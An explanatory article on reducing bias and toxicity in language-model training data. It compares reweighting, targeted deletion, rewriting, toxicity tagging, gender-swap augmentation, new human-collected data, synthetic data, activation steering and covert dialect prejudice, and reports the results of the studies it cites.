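| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
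| Reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Subsampling and reweighting did about equally well, although subsampling threw away more than 95% of the data in every task except CivilComments. For CelebA it kept four groups of 1,387 pictures, for Waterbirds four groups of 56, and for MultiNLI six groups of 1,521 sentence pairs. Training on the subsample took 5 minutes for each pass through the data, instead of 33.

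The CivilComments result matters most for filtering, because the model trained in that task is a toxicity classifier. Balancing its training data raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring group by more than 10 percentage points. Before filtering a pretraining corpus, a developer could use the same method to build a filter that makes fewer mistakes about comments that mention minorities.

Reweighting loses its effect when a model is large enough to fit every training example perfectly. Once the model has no error on an example, doubling that example's weight changes nothing. Developers can prevent this by stopping training early or by penalising complicated solutions. Without these precautions, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 12 points with reweighting but only 1.5 with subsampling. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports a similar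 contrast on CelebA. A large model with subsampling had an error rate of 15.1% on the worst group, compared with 25.6% for a smaller model with reweighting, although their average error rates were nearly the same.

There is also a theoretical reason why deleting data can help. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes software for testing models when the sources of their data change, cites work by Chaudhuri and colleagues on classifiers that leave the widest possible gap between two labels. Rare examples at the edge of the data strongly affect such a classifier's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. A large group has more of these extreme examples because of its size, so removing some of its data reduces its influence on the boundary between the labels.

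These results don't justify deleting 95% of a pretraining corpus. The models Idrissi and colleagues tested had all been trained on large general collections of photographs or text, so they needed only a few examples to learn the final task. A language model in pretraining has had no such earlier training. Even in these tests, group DRO was more than 8 points better than either simple method on MultiNLI, where the misleading words appear in only a small part of the data. The researchers suggest that simple balancing lost more there by discarding useful information than it gained by removing the false clue.

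### Deleting only the examples that do harm

Subsampling deletes examples at random, but some examples harm a group much more than others. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) present a way to find and delete the more harmful ones.

1. Train a model, then estimate how much each training example raises or lowers its confidence in the right answer on each test example. The estimate comes from comparing how the two examples would adjust the model. The researchers average it over many models, typically 100, each trained on half of the data.
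2. Average these effects within each group, using a small test set for which the groups are known.
3. Combine the group averages into one score for each training example, giving more influence to groups on which the model does badly.
4. Delete every training example with a negative score and train again.

In step 3, each group's influence is proportional to *e*<sup>loss</sup>, where the loss is the model's average error on that group. If the loss is 1.0 for older women and 0.2 for older men, the women have 69% of the influence and the men have 31%. A photograph that lowers the result for the women by 3 units and raises it for the men by 4 then scores −3 × 0.69 + 4 × 0.31, or about −0.8, and is deleted. With equal weights, it would score +0.5 and be kept.

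The researchers tried this on pictures of celebrities labelled "young" or "old". Young women and old men outnumbered young men and old women by four to one, so a model could guess a person's age from their gender. The model's accuracy on the group it did worst on was 56.7%. Balancing the groups by deleting 30,000 of the 50,000 pictures raised this to 68.5%. Targeted deletion raised it to 75.6% while removing only about 10,000.

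Reweighting also reached 75.6% on this task without deleting any pictures, but it requires group labels for every training example, while targeted deletion requires them only for the small test set. On the other three tasks in the study, targeted deletion beat reweighting by 1.6 to 7.6 points.

Many of the most harmful pictures had wrong labels. Some came from odd categories such as "young" people with "gray hair", which included people with platinum blond hair. Part of the gain therefore came from removing errors the developer would have wanted to fix anyway.

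The method depends on the test set having fair labels. If the test set for a hiring model contained the same unfairly low ratings of women as the training data, the method would keep the examples that best reproduce those ratings. It also requires calculations for every training example across many models. This is manageable for 50,000 photographs but takes a very large amount of computation for a pretraining corpus.

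### Results for tables of personal data

Most research on correcting data concerns tables of personal details, such as census or court records. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested eight methods on four such datasets with three types of model. They focused on models trained on synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble real ones while adding noise to protect people's privacy.

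Reweighting was the most dependable of the three methods that change the data. It narrowed the gap between groups in how often they received a positive answer, but did much less to narrow the gap in how often the model gave a positive answer to people who deserved one, and it lowered accuracy somewhat. A more aggressive method, which transforms the records to make group membership hard to detect, brought both gaps close to zero but greatly reduced accuracy. On the court records, the transformed data sometimes contained only one of the two outcomes, so no model could learn from it. The third method changed little.

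Adjusting a model's answers after training usually worked better than correcting the data. Angelozzi and Arcolezi scored each result by its distance from perfect accuracy and no gap, counting both equally. The better of two such adjustments beat the best data correction in 72.8% of 11,088 comparisons, but its average advantage was only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of these adjustments use a different threshold for each group, so the developer has to know a person's group when making the decision. With Kamiran and Calders' methods, the developer needs to know the group only during training, which matters where the law forbids using sex or ethnicity in the decision.

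Whether correction appears to reduce bias also depends on the measure. Across all eight methods, correction narrowed the gap between groups in positive answers in 74.4% of comparisons, but narrowed the gap in accuracy in only 40%. On average, the accuracy gap grew by 2 percentage points, which a developer who reports only the gap in positive answers would miss.

*Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) explains why correcting the data can reduce accuracy so much. In its example, a bank predicts which borrowers will default. Postcodes correlate with race, so a cautious developer might block their influence. But a postcode can also show that a borrower lives in a town whose only large factory is about to close, and the correction would remove that information too. The researchers propose estimating the hidden factor, here the local economy, and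 keeping only the part of it that is unrelated to race.

Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) show mathematically in *Task-tailored Pre-processing* that making two groups' data look alike is a stricter requirement than making a model's predictions for them alike. A developer who needs only the predictions to match can therefore lose useful information unnecessarily by changing all of the data. Sohn, Lin and Song also warn that weights learned for one neural network may not make another kind of model fairer, which is a problem for anyone who publishes a corrected dataset for others to use.

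### When these methods fail

Most of these methods require a label showing which group each example belongs to. When Idrissi and colleagues chose their final models by average accuracy, as a developer without group labels would have to, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points with subsampling and 17.2 points with reweighting. Balancing only the class labels, such as "blond" and "not blond", is not a safe substitute for balancing the groups. When the researchers subsampled that way, worst-group accuracy averaged 69.6%, lower than with ordinary training, perhaps because random deletion removed many of the few examples from small groups.

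Jain and colleagues have a version of targeted deletion that works without group labels. It looks for test examples whose predictions depend on different training examples from the rest and treats them as a group. On the task with pictures of young and old people, it did as well as the version with labels. But no such method can work for every possible group, because anyone could define a group as "the people this model gets wrong", and the model's accuracy on that group would always be zero. This method finds only groups whose predictions depend on different training examples, and those may not be the groups the developer is worried about.

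For web text, the developer usually has to guess the group with a classifier, and reweighting amplifies the classifier's mistakes. Deas and colleagues found that most of the C4 pages that scored highest for African American Language didn't contain the dialect, so doubling their weight would mostly give more weight to text such as lists of search terms.

Extreme weights are another danger. Suppose the employer had hired 39 of 50 men but only one of 50 women. That woman's record would get a weight of 20, and the effective sample size would fall from 100 to about 20. If she played chess, the model might learn that chess players make good employees. The developer could cap the weights at 5, but the weighted hiring rate would then be 14% for women and 40% for men, so much of the gap would remain.

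If the employer had hired no women, the formula would divide by zero, and there would be no records of hired women to give more weight to. The same problem can be harder to notice in a large corpus. If a filter removed every photograph of breastfeeding, giving more weight to other pictures of women would restore women's share of the data, but the model would have no pictures of breastfeeding to learn from. The developer would have to loosen the filter or add new examples.

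## Rewriting, tagging and adding text

Instead of deleting documents, developers can rewrite prejudiced passages, tag them, or add text that contradicts a stereotype or comes from a group missing from the corpus. These methods keep information that deletion would lose, but they can put false or artificial material into the training data.

### Rewriting prejudiced passages

In rewriting, a language model finds the offensive part of a text and rephrases it while trying to keep the meaning. It might turn "Those idiots from up north can't drive" into "People from up north can't drive". This removes the insult but keeps the stereotype, which may be why polite rewriting reduced bias so little in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*.

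Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, describe a rewriting system with four steps:

1. Train a small language model on hateful statements, so that it learns which words such text uses.
2. Give a larger, ordinary model the original text and an instruction to rewrite it acceptably.
3. While the larger model writes, compare the two models' probabilities for the next token. Lower the scores of tokens that the small model favours more. The more the two models differ, the more tokens this affects and the larger the reduction.
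4. Produce 18 versions with different amounts of randomness, and keep the one that scores highest on 0.5 × (1 − toxicity) + 0.5 × similarity to the original.

A version with a toxicity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.85, while a more faithful version with a toxicity of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.95 scores only 0.775.

To test the result, the researchers further trained six existing models on 640 rewritten texts, then had them continue statements about minorities. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic, and the share of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

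| Model | Toxic output before | Toxic output after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54% | 18% | 31.8% | 30.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59% | 16% | 40.9% | 38.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | 79% | 16% | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| Falcon 7B | 59% | 13% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39% | 20% | 49.4% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 20% | 47.2% | 44.2% |

Toxic output fell by roughly half to four fifths, and MMLU scores fell by 1 to 4 points. GPT-2 XL also wrote less toxic text about disability, a subject deliberately left out of the rewritten texts. However, its writing became more repetitive, with about half as many distinct word pairs for its length.

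This is only indirect evidence about pretraining, because nobody trained a model from the start on a rewritten corpus. The models had already learned from unfiltered text, and 640 short examples changed how they used it. Detoxify, the classifier that helped choose the rewrites, also scored the models, which may make the results look better than they are.

Some of the published rewrites are still prejudiced. One replaces a slur for Jews with the ordinary word but keeps the claim that they have taken control. Another turns a wish to stab a family into a wish to "intervene harshly". A similarity score can't detect the prejudice left in the first rewrite, because keeping the claim raises the score. *Text Detoxification* (2025) describes one earlier system that removes toxicity but keeps little of the meaning, and another that keeps the meaning but leaves more toxicity.

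### What a softened text loses

Rewriting does the most damage when the details or wording are the evidence. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn harmful web pages into safer educational text. One page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It mentions three Black victims and explains that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent talks about racism and hurtful behaviour. The published part of the conversation leaves out the city, the year, the number of victims and the souvenir trade. A model trained on it could learn that lynching was wrong, but almost nothing about what happened in Duluth.

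Rewriting can make testimony lose its character even if it preserves the facts. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, including some transcripts of oral histories. When asked to improve the stories, the models used 31% fewer contractions and 9% fewer first-person pronouns relative to the length of the text. They also used fewer words like "because", more abstract nouns like "realization", and more phrases like "looking back". These changes made the narrators sound as if they were reflecting on events from a distance instead of living through them.

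Asking the models only to "rewrite" the stories had a similar effect. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by about a third. Yet the similarity scores between originals and rewrites averaged 0.84 to 0.90, so a system that checks only similarity of meaning would probably have accepted most of these texts. None of the instructions were about prejudice, and a model that changes only a few flagged phrases might do less damage.

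A rewriting model can also introduce its own biases, which become a pattern across the whole corpus if one model rewrites millions of pages. *CLEAR* (2025) cites evidence that language models tend to be wordy and to use positive language, which could make an account of discrimination sound less serious. All three models in van Nuenen's study changed the 13 features he measured in the same direction, so switching to another model may not help.

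Rewriting puts dialect at particular risk, because a model may treat unusual grammar or spelling as a mistake. The words lost from Shao and colleagues' texts include slurs and misspellings, but also "waterfall", "pillow" and "informative". Developers who rewrite text should therefore keep the originals and have people who know the dialect or the history compare a sample of them with the rewrites.

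### Tagging text with a label

Tagging leaves the text unchanged and adds a label, so the model learns what kind of text follows each label. A harmless document might become "This is a non-toxic post. Post: The library opens at nine." After training, the developer puts the same label in front of a request to get harmless text.

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) split a corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective. It added a toxic label to 90% of the samples that scored 0.5 or more and a non-toxic label to 90% of those below 0.1. The other samples stayed unlabelled, so the model also learned to handle text without labels.

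Across four models with up to 1.3 billion weights, putting the non-toxic label before a prompt cut the probability of toxic output by an average of 61%. Filtering cut it by 17%, even though harmless samples replaced the toxic ones to keep the amount of data equal. In a model with 8.3 billion weights, the label cut it by 69.5% and filtering by 19.6%. Most of the benefit depended on using the label in the prompt. Without it, the average reduction was 54 percentage points smaller.

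Tagging was no better than this filter at preserving a model's ability to recognise offensive text. Scores on four tests of this ability rose by 1.3% with tagging and 2.5% with filtering. But in a separate experiment, deleting toxic documents without replacing them lowered the scores by 8%. Replacing deleted text may therefore prevent some of the damage that Longpre and colleagues found.

The form of the label matters too. Prabhumoye and colleagues also tried numbers, using "toxicity: 0.1" for all harmless samples and "toxicity: 0.5" for all toxic ones. This reduced the probability of toxic output by 36% in their smallest test, but labelling every sample with its exact score reduced it by only 7%, possibly because the model saw too few examples of each score. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) uses both kinds of label as a baseline for steering a finished model.

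A label can also name the source of a text, which avoids the need for a toxicity classifier. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), putting Wikipedia's web address before the output reduced toxicity in an ordinary model, and reduced it more in a model trained with source labels.

If Perspective has labelled a harmless dialect as toxic, asking the model for non-toxic text will steer it away from that dialect, even though it has learned it. Anyone who can put the toxic label before a prompt can also use it to request abusive text.

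### Combining labels, rewriting and explanations

Maini and colleagues combined these methods in a model with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and rewrote those with scores of 1 to 3. They turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, then turned such conversations into articles about the ethics involved. They also inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe text. As the model writes, a search procedure compares possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

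The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after further training on school mathematics, which can weaken a model's safety training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus ethical explanations | 20.0% |
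| The same, plus warning markers and the search procedure | About 8% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, perhaps because it had never seen them handled well. The researchers added the other parts one after another, so the figures don't show how well each would work alone. The requests also cover subjects such as hacking and fraud, and a model that refuses them may still associate nurses with women.

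*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that the added text also preserved some factual knowledge. A model that received it from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for a model trained only on safe pages. The benefit shrank when the text was added later, with scores of 10.0% when it was introduced after 20% of training and 5.8% after 60%. The average over seven tests differed little, at 37.2% with the text from the start and 36.1% with safe pages only.

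Models that first trained on safe pages for 20% or 60% of pretraining were often the safest in ordinary use, but the search procedure worked best when the markers were present from the beginning.

### Adding gender-swapped sentences

Gender swapping reduced bias with little loss of ability in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. It is a form of counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of sentences with one group swapped for another. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) gives an example in which a mother of two who works as a software engineer becomes a father with the same job. If the model trains on both versions, gender no longer helps it predict the job.

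*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called counterfactual data augmentation. It copies every training example and swaps gendered words in the copy, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". It uses grammar to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his", and it leaves words that refer to a named person unchanged, so that "Queen Elizabeth" does not become "King Elizabeth". In a test on a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to, the method reduced gender bias about occupations by 66%, while the model's accuracy score changed only from 67.2 to 67.4.

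Copying every example doubles the size of the corpus and, for the same number of passes through the data, the computation needed for training. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's All in the Name* that it also distorts word counts, since a word that occurred once now occurs twice and almost every count is even. They instead swap the words in a randomly chosen half of the documents, which keeps the corpus at its original size but loses the original version of those documents.

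Leaving named people alone can also strengthen gender bias. If a text describes Tom as a powerful executive and calls him "he", the program copies it unchanged, which reinforces the link between men and executives. Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore swap first names as well. They paired the 2,500 most common American names of each gender, matching them approximately by how common and how gender-specific they are. After name swapping, words that had been strongly associated with one gender clustered much less by gender.

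Swapping can also produce false or senseless sentences. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) used 98,583 rewrites by people to train a model that changes references to gender, race or age. In one example, Queen Victoria becomes "King Victor", who still has to live with his mother until he marries Albert. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not preserve all facts, and argue that research data need not describe the world exactly. That argument doesn't help a developer whose product answers questions about history or medicine. A page on cervical screening, for instance, would give wrong advice if every "she" became "he".

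A language model that Qian and colleagues pretrained on altered text was generally fairer than one trained on the original text, and it performed as well on other tasks. Developers can reduce the risk of introducing false statements by leaving encyclopedias, news and medical pages unchanged. Swapping gendered words does little about a direct generalisation, since "women like shopping" becomes "men like shopping".

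*Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019) explains that simply swapping gendered words from a list produces ungrammatical sentences in languages like Spanish and Hebrew. In these languages, changing one word's gender means changing other words to agree with it.

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger model to rephrase swapped sentences and add context, then removes the sentences that the model being corrected finds most ambiguous. The paper reports less bias without the usual loss of language ability, but it tests only small models, the newest with about one billion weights. The added context could also contain the larger model's own stereotypes.

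### Collecting new data from people

None of these methods can supply everyday speech that is missing from the corpus. Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, worked with Google to record African American English for speech recognition software. New recordings were needed partly because earlier software had failed. According to Howard, many Black users had become used to changing how they speak to voice software, so speech data contained little natural dialect.

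The researchers held events on technology and data privacy in several cities, with Black panelists who lived and worked there, and invited people to sign up for three weeks of recording. Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025) reports that more than 530 people in 32 states took part and received up to $599 each. Their answers to questions such as "What are your hobbies?" produced 600 hours of speech. Howard owns the data and controls its licensing. Google may use the data to improve its products, but apart from Google, the university at first gave access only to researchers at historically Black institutions.

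If 530 participants had all received the maximum, the payments would have totaled about $317,000, or $530 per hour of speech, not counting staff, travel and transcription. At 150 words a minute, 600 hours contain about 5.4 million words, while C4 has about 156 billion. A collection this size is too small to change a web corpus much by itself. It could be more useful for testing filters or for post-training, where each example has more influence.

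People who volunteer at such events may also differ from other speakers of the dialect. Before they consent, participants should know that a developer can't easily remove one person's contribution from a trained model.

### Generating synthetic examples

A language model can write new examples much more cheaply. A developer might ask for a thousand short self-introductions by Hispanic nurses, but the texts may describe far fewer than a thousand distinct people. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had five models write self-descriptions for people of different genders and ethnicities. Those for nonbinary people were less varied and contained more words that set the group apart, a possible sign of stereotyping. The descriptions for Hispanic and Middle Eastern people had similar problems, while those for men were among the most varied. The method may therefore work worst for the groups that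 most need extra data. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites other research in which models misrepresented demographic groups and understated the differences within them.

Synthetic data can also underrepresent groups. *Privasis* (2026), a large dataset of invented personal records, has too few East Asian, Latin American, Hispanic and Mestizo people compared with real populations. Its records also became much less varied when the researchers stopped specifying the type and format of each one. A developer can likewise correct the imbalance between groups by specifying how many people to generate from each, but this won't make the individual descriptions more realistic.

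Dialect is even harder to generate. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) warns that repeated training on generated text can remove rare forms, which often make a dialect distinctive. Suppose a grammatical construction occurs in one of every 1,000 sentences, and a model that reproduces it at exactly that rate generates 1,000 sentences to train the next model. The chance that none of them contains the construction is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%, in which case the next model can't learn it from them. For a construction in one of every 100 sentences, the chance is only 0.004%. Keeping real text alongside the synthetic text in the training data helps prevent this loss.

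### Comparing the methods

The choice of method depends on the problem. Tagging suits abusive text that the model needs to recognise, and gender swapping suits a stereotype spread across many ordinary sentences. If a group's own language is missing from the data, only new data from its members can reliably supply it.

| Method | Information kept | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Much of the meaning, but often not the details or the writer's voice | A language model has to process every flagged passage, sometimes many times | Prejudice survives in polite wording, or historical facts disappear |
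| Tagging | All of the text | A classifier has to score the whole corpus | Wrong labels steer the model away from harmless dialect, and users can request toxic text |
| Gender swapping | Everything if the originals stay, less if swapped versions replace them | Up to twice as much text to train on | False facts and ungrammatical sentences |
| New data from people | All existing text, plus natural language from the group | Recruitment, payment and transcription make each word expensive | Too little text, from volunteers who may not be typical |
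| Synthetic examples | All existing text, but little reliable new information about the group | Cheap to generate, but people have to check the results | Repetitive or stereotyped examples that lack rare forms |

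## Keeping prejudiced text and correcting the model afterwards

A developer can also leave prejudiced text in the corpus and correct the trained model, either through post-training or by adjusting the model while it runs. This avoids deleting harmless pages about a group. But the base model will write more abuse than one trained on filtered text, so the result depends on how well the correction works and whether anyone can undo it.

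### The case for leaving the text in

A model needs some idea of what an insult is to avoid using one, flag one in somebody else's comment or explain why it hurts. Filtering removes examples it could learn this from, and Longpre and colleagues found that their filtered models were worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering also leaves behind the stereotypes in ordinary sentences, so the developer has to correct the model anyway. On this view, the best training data is whatever makes the correction work best, even if the base model looks worse.

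Park, Han and colleagues (2021) gave three reasons in *KLUE* for not filtering hateful and biased text. KLUE is a set of tests of Korean language understanding, released with several language models. The models' pretraining corpus had about 473 million sentences from news, books, web pages, an online encyclopedia and public petitions, too many for people to check. Software could not check them reliably either, because whether a sentence is hateful depends heavily on its context. And a model that had never seen such text could not later help to detect or correct it, for example as an "anti-expert", a model that knows hateful language and steers another model away from it. The small model in Shao and colleagues' rewriting system acts as an anti-expert.

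The KLUE team filtered biased and toxic examples out of the test data. It kept hateful text in the pretraining corpus but replaced personal details, such as phone numbers, with invented ones. Keeping the hateful text was less risky than it would be for a chatbot, because KLUE's largest model has only 337 million weights and the models mostly analyse text. For example, they sort headlines or find an answer in a passage.

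According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the AI company Reflection took the opposite approach with a much larger model, filtering harmful content out of the pretraining data and then also training the model to refuse harmful requests. In Reflection's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, so post-training can have false positives too.

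Even a developer who keeps prejudiced text may lose much of it to other filters. After removing duplicates, Reflection had about 47 trillion tokens of English web text, and its quality filters kept 6.7 trillion, or 14%. The share of prejudiced text in the remaining data doesn't necessarily fall, because the quality classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested tended to keep flagged sentences. Reflection is only one company, and other leading developers may filter differently. Some developers' reports don't mention filtering at all.

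### Why rare ideas may be harder to correct

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* proposes a way in which toxic text could make a model easier to correct. As a neural network reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and it seems to represent many ideas as directions in the space of those numbers. It has more ideas to represent than dimensions to put them in, so some directions have to overlap. The researchers define the "entanglement" of idea *i* as its largest overlap with any other idea:

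entanglement = max |*v*<sub>*i*</sub> · *v*<sub>*j*</sub>| over all *j* other than *i*

Here each *v* is a vector of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the idea's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. If the direction for insults overlaps by 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, pushing the activations one unit away from insults also pushes them 0.8 units away from informal speech. If the overlap were 0.1, the same push would hardly affect informal speech.

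The researchers first tried this with a tiny model that had to represent 12 patterns in 4 dimensions. With *N* patterns and *M* dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√[(*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)]

which is 0.43 here. In practice, the typical entanglement was about 0.8. The researchers made some of the patterns rarer than the others in the training data and trained the model ten times on each mixture. The rare patterns were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell sharply as they became more common. If toxicity behaves in the same way, a model trained on filtered text will have a blurred idea of it, and any attempt to suppress it will damage harmless abilities.

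### Adding 4chan to the training data

To test this on real language, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion weights, on C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few restrictions. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The researchers trained each version twice.

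Increasing the share of 4chan text, up to 20%, made the base models write more toxic text. It also made them better at recognising toxicity, and a moderate amount raised their scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test. The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell toxic sentences from harmless ones using only a model's activations. They did this for two of the models, with one probe for each attention head, a component that passes information between words. The probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none. Probes on more of its heads also reached high accuracy, which matters more for correction.

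Steering uses such heads to change what a model writes without changing its weights. The researchers picked 30 heads and shifted their activations away from the toxic direction as the model wrote. A larger shift removes more toxicity but damages the writing more. The table compares steering with other corrections. Toxicity is Perspective's score from 0 to 100 for the models' continuations of two sets of prompts, Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Loss measures how badly each model predicts ordinary web text.

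| Correction | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RTP, no 4chan | RTP, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
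| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it before correction, but less toxic with every correction. The benefit was large for preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, but only about 2 points for training on example answers. Weak steering of the 4chan model also gave lower toxicity and lower loss than either of Prabhumoye and colleagues' tagging methods. Steering worked best when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. At higher shares, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the steered model without 4chan text.

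### How far the 4chan result carries

Some of the lowest toxicity scores came from models that had become much less fluent. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which is roughly like going from 14 equally likely choices for each token to 25. The fairest comparison is therefore between results with similar losses. The 4chan model with weak steering had lower toxicity on both sets of prompts, and a lower loss, than the other model with medium steering. But the 4chan model with medium steering and the other with strong steering had similar losses, and the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3).

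The gain on Toxigen may be larger because the researchers also trained their probes on Toxigen sentences. Every toxicity score came from Perspective, so a steered model could lower its score partly by avoiding harmless mentions of minorities. The researchers did not have people read the output.

The 4chan models also trained on more text in total, and no control model trained on the same amount of extra harmless text. The extra training could explain the better MMLU scores. It is less likely to explain the steering results, because it did not make the 4chan model better at predicting ordinary web pages.

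A bigger difficulty is that the experiment added toxic text, whereas most developers have to decide whether to delete it. Mendu and colleagues estimated that about 0.2% of Common Crawl pages are hateful, so a share of 10% is far above what a developer would get from unfiltered web text. Even without the 4chan text, the training data included some hateful text from C4. All the added text also came from one forum with its own slang. A probe may partly have learned to recognise that style, which would be easier to steer away from than prejudice scattered over millions of ordinary pages.

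It is also unclear whether the result holds for large models. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as were used for the models in the 4chan experiment. If 0.2% of such a corpus were hateful, that would be about 48 billion tokens, more than any entire corpus in the experiment. If the benefit depends on the number of toxic examples, a large model may learn a clear representation of toxicity even after fairly strict filtering, and keeping the removed text would add little. The benefit could persist if it depends instead on the share of toxic text in the corpus. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the number and share of toxic examples rose together.

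### Correction with an outside classifier

Some methods correct a model without using its own idea of toxicity. In Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, the correction changes the numbers that represent the user's prompt, known as embeddings:

1. Add small random changes to the embeddings, let the model continue each altered version, and score every continuation for toxicity.
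2. Estimate from the scores which change lowers toxicity fastest.
3. Move the embeddings a short way in that direction, without letting them drift too far from the original prompt.
4. Repeat, usually fewer than four times, and stop once the score is below 0.5.

The estimate in step 2 is the average of

[*T*(*X* + *μU*) − *T*(*X*)] ÷ *μ* × *U*

where *X* stands for the embeddings, *U* for a random change, *μ* for its size and *T* for the toxicity of the continuation. A change that raises toxicity therefore pushes the embeddings the opposite way. The method reduced toxicity in four base models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and usually kept the text more fluent than rival methods did for the same reduction. It needs no training, but the model has to write several continuations for every answer.

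The method also depends completely on the classifier. Saglam and Kalogerias used Perspective and cite earlier work in which its labels, at a threshold of 0.5, matched those of human raters 88% of the time. A developer who kept the training data intact to avoid a classifier's mistakes about dialect could then find the same mistakes in the model's answers, much as Xu and colleagues found with other detoxification methods.

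### Prejudice that human feedback leaves in place

Toxicity scores can also fall while a prejudice remains in a form they don't measure. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for prejudice that appears only when a model has to infer who is speaking. They gave models the same message in African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up") and in standard American English ("I am so happy when I wake up"). They put each version into a prompt that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities of possible next words. If "lazy" is twice as likely after the first version as after the second, the model associates laziness with the dialect.

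The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with adjectives from studies that had recorded Americans' racial stereotypes since 1933. The stereotypes that African American English triggered in the models were more negative than any those studies had found in people. When asked openly about African Americans, most of the models answered much more positively. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained using human feedback, the top adjectives were all positive for African Americans and all negative for speakers of the dialect.

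To see what human feedback had changed, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which was trained without it. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives for African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05. Those for speakers of the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, which is not a significant change. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback. But the result is consistent with the finding that the gap between open and hidden stereotypes was widest in the two models trained with human feedback.

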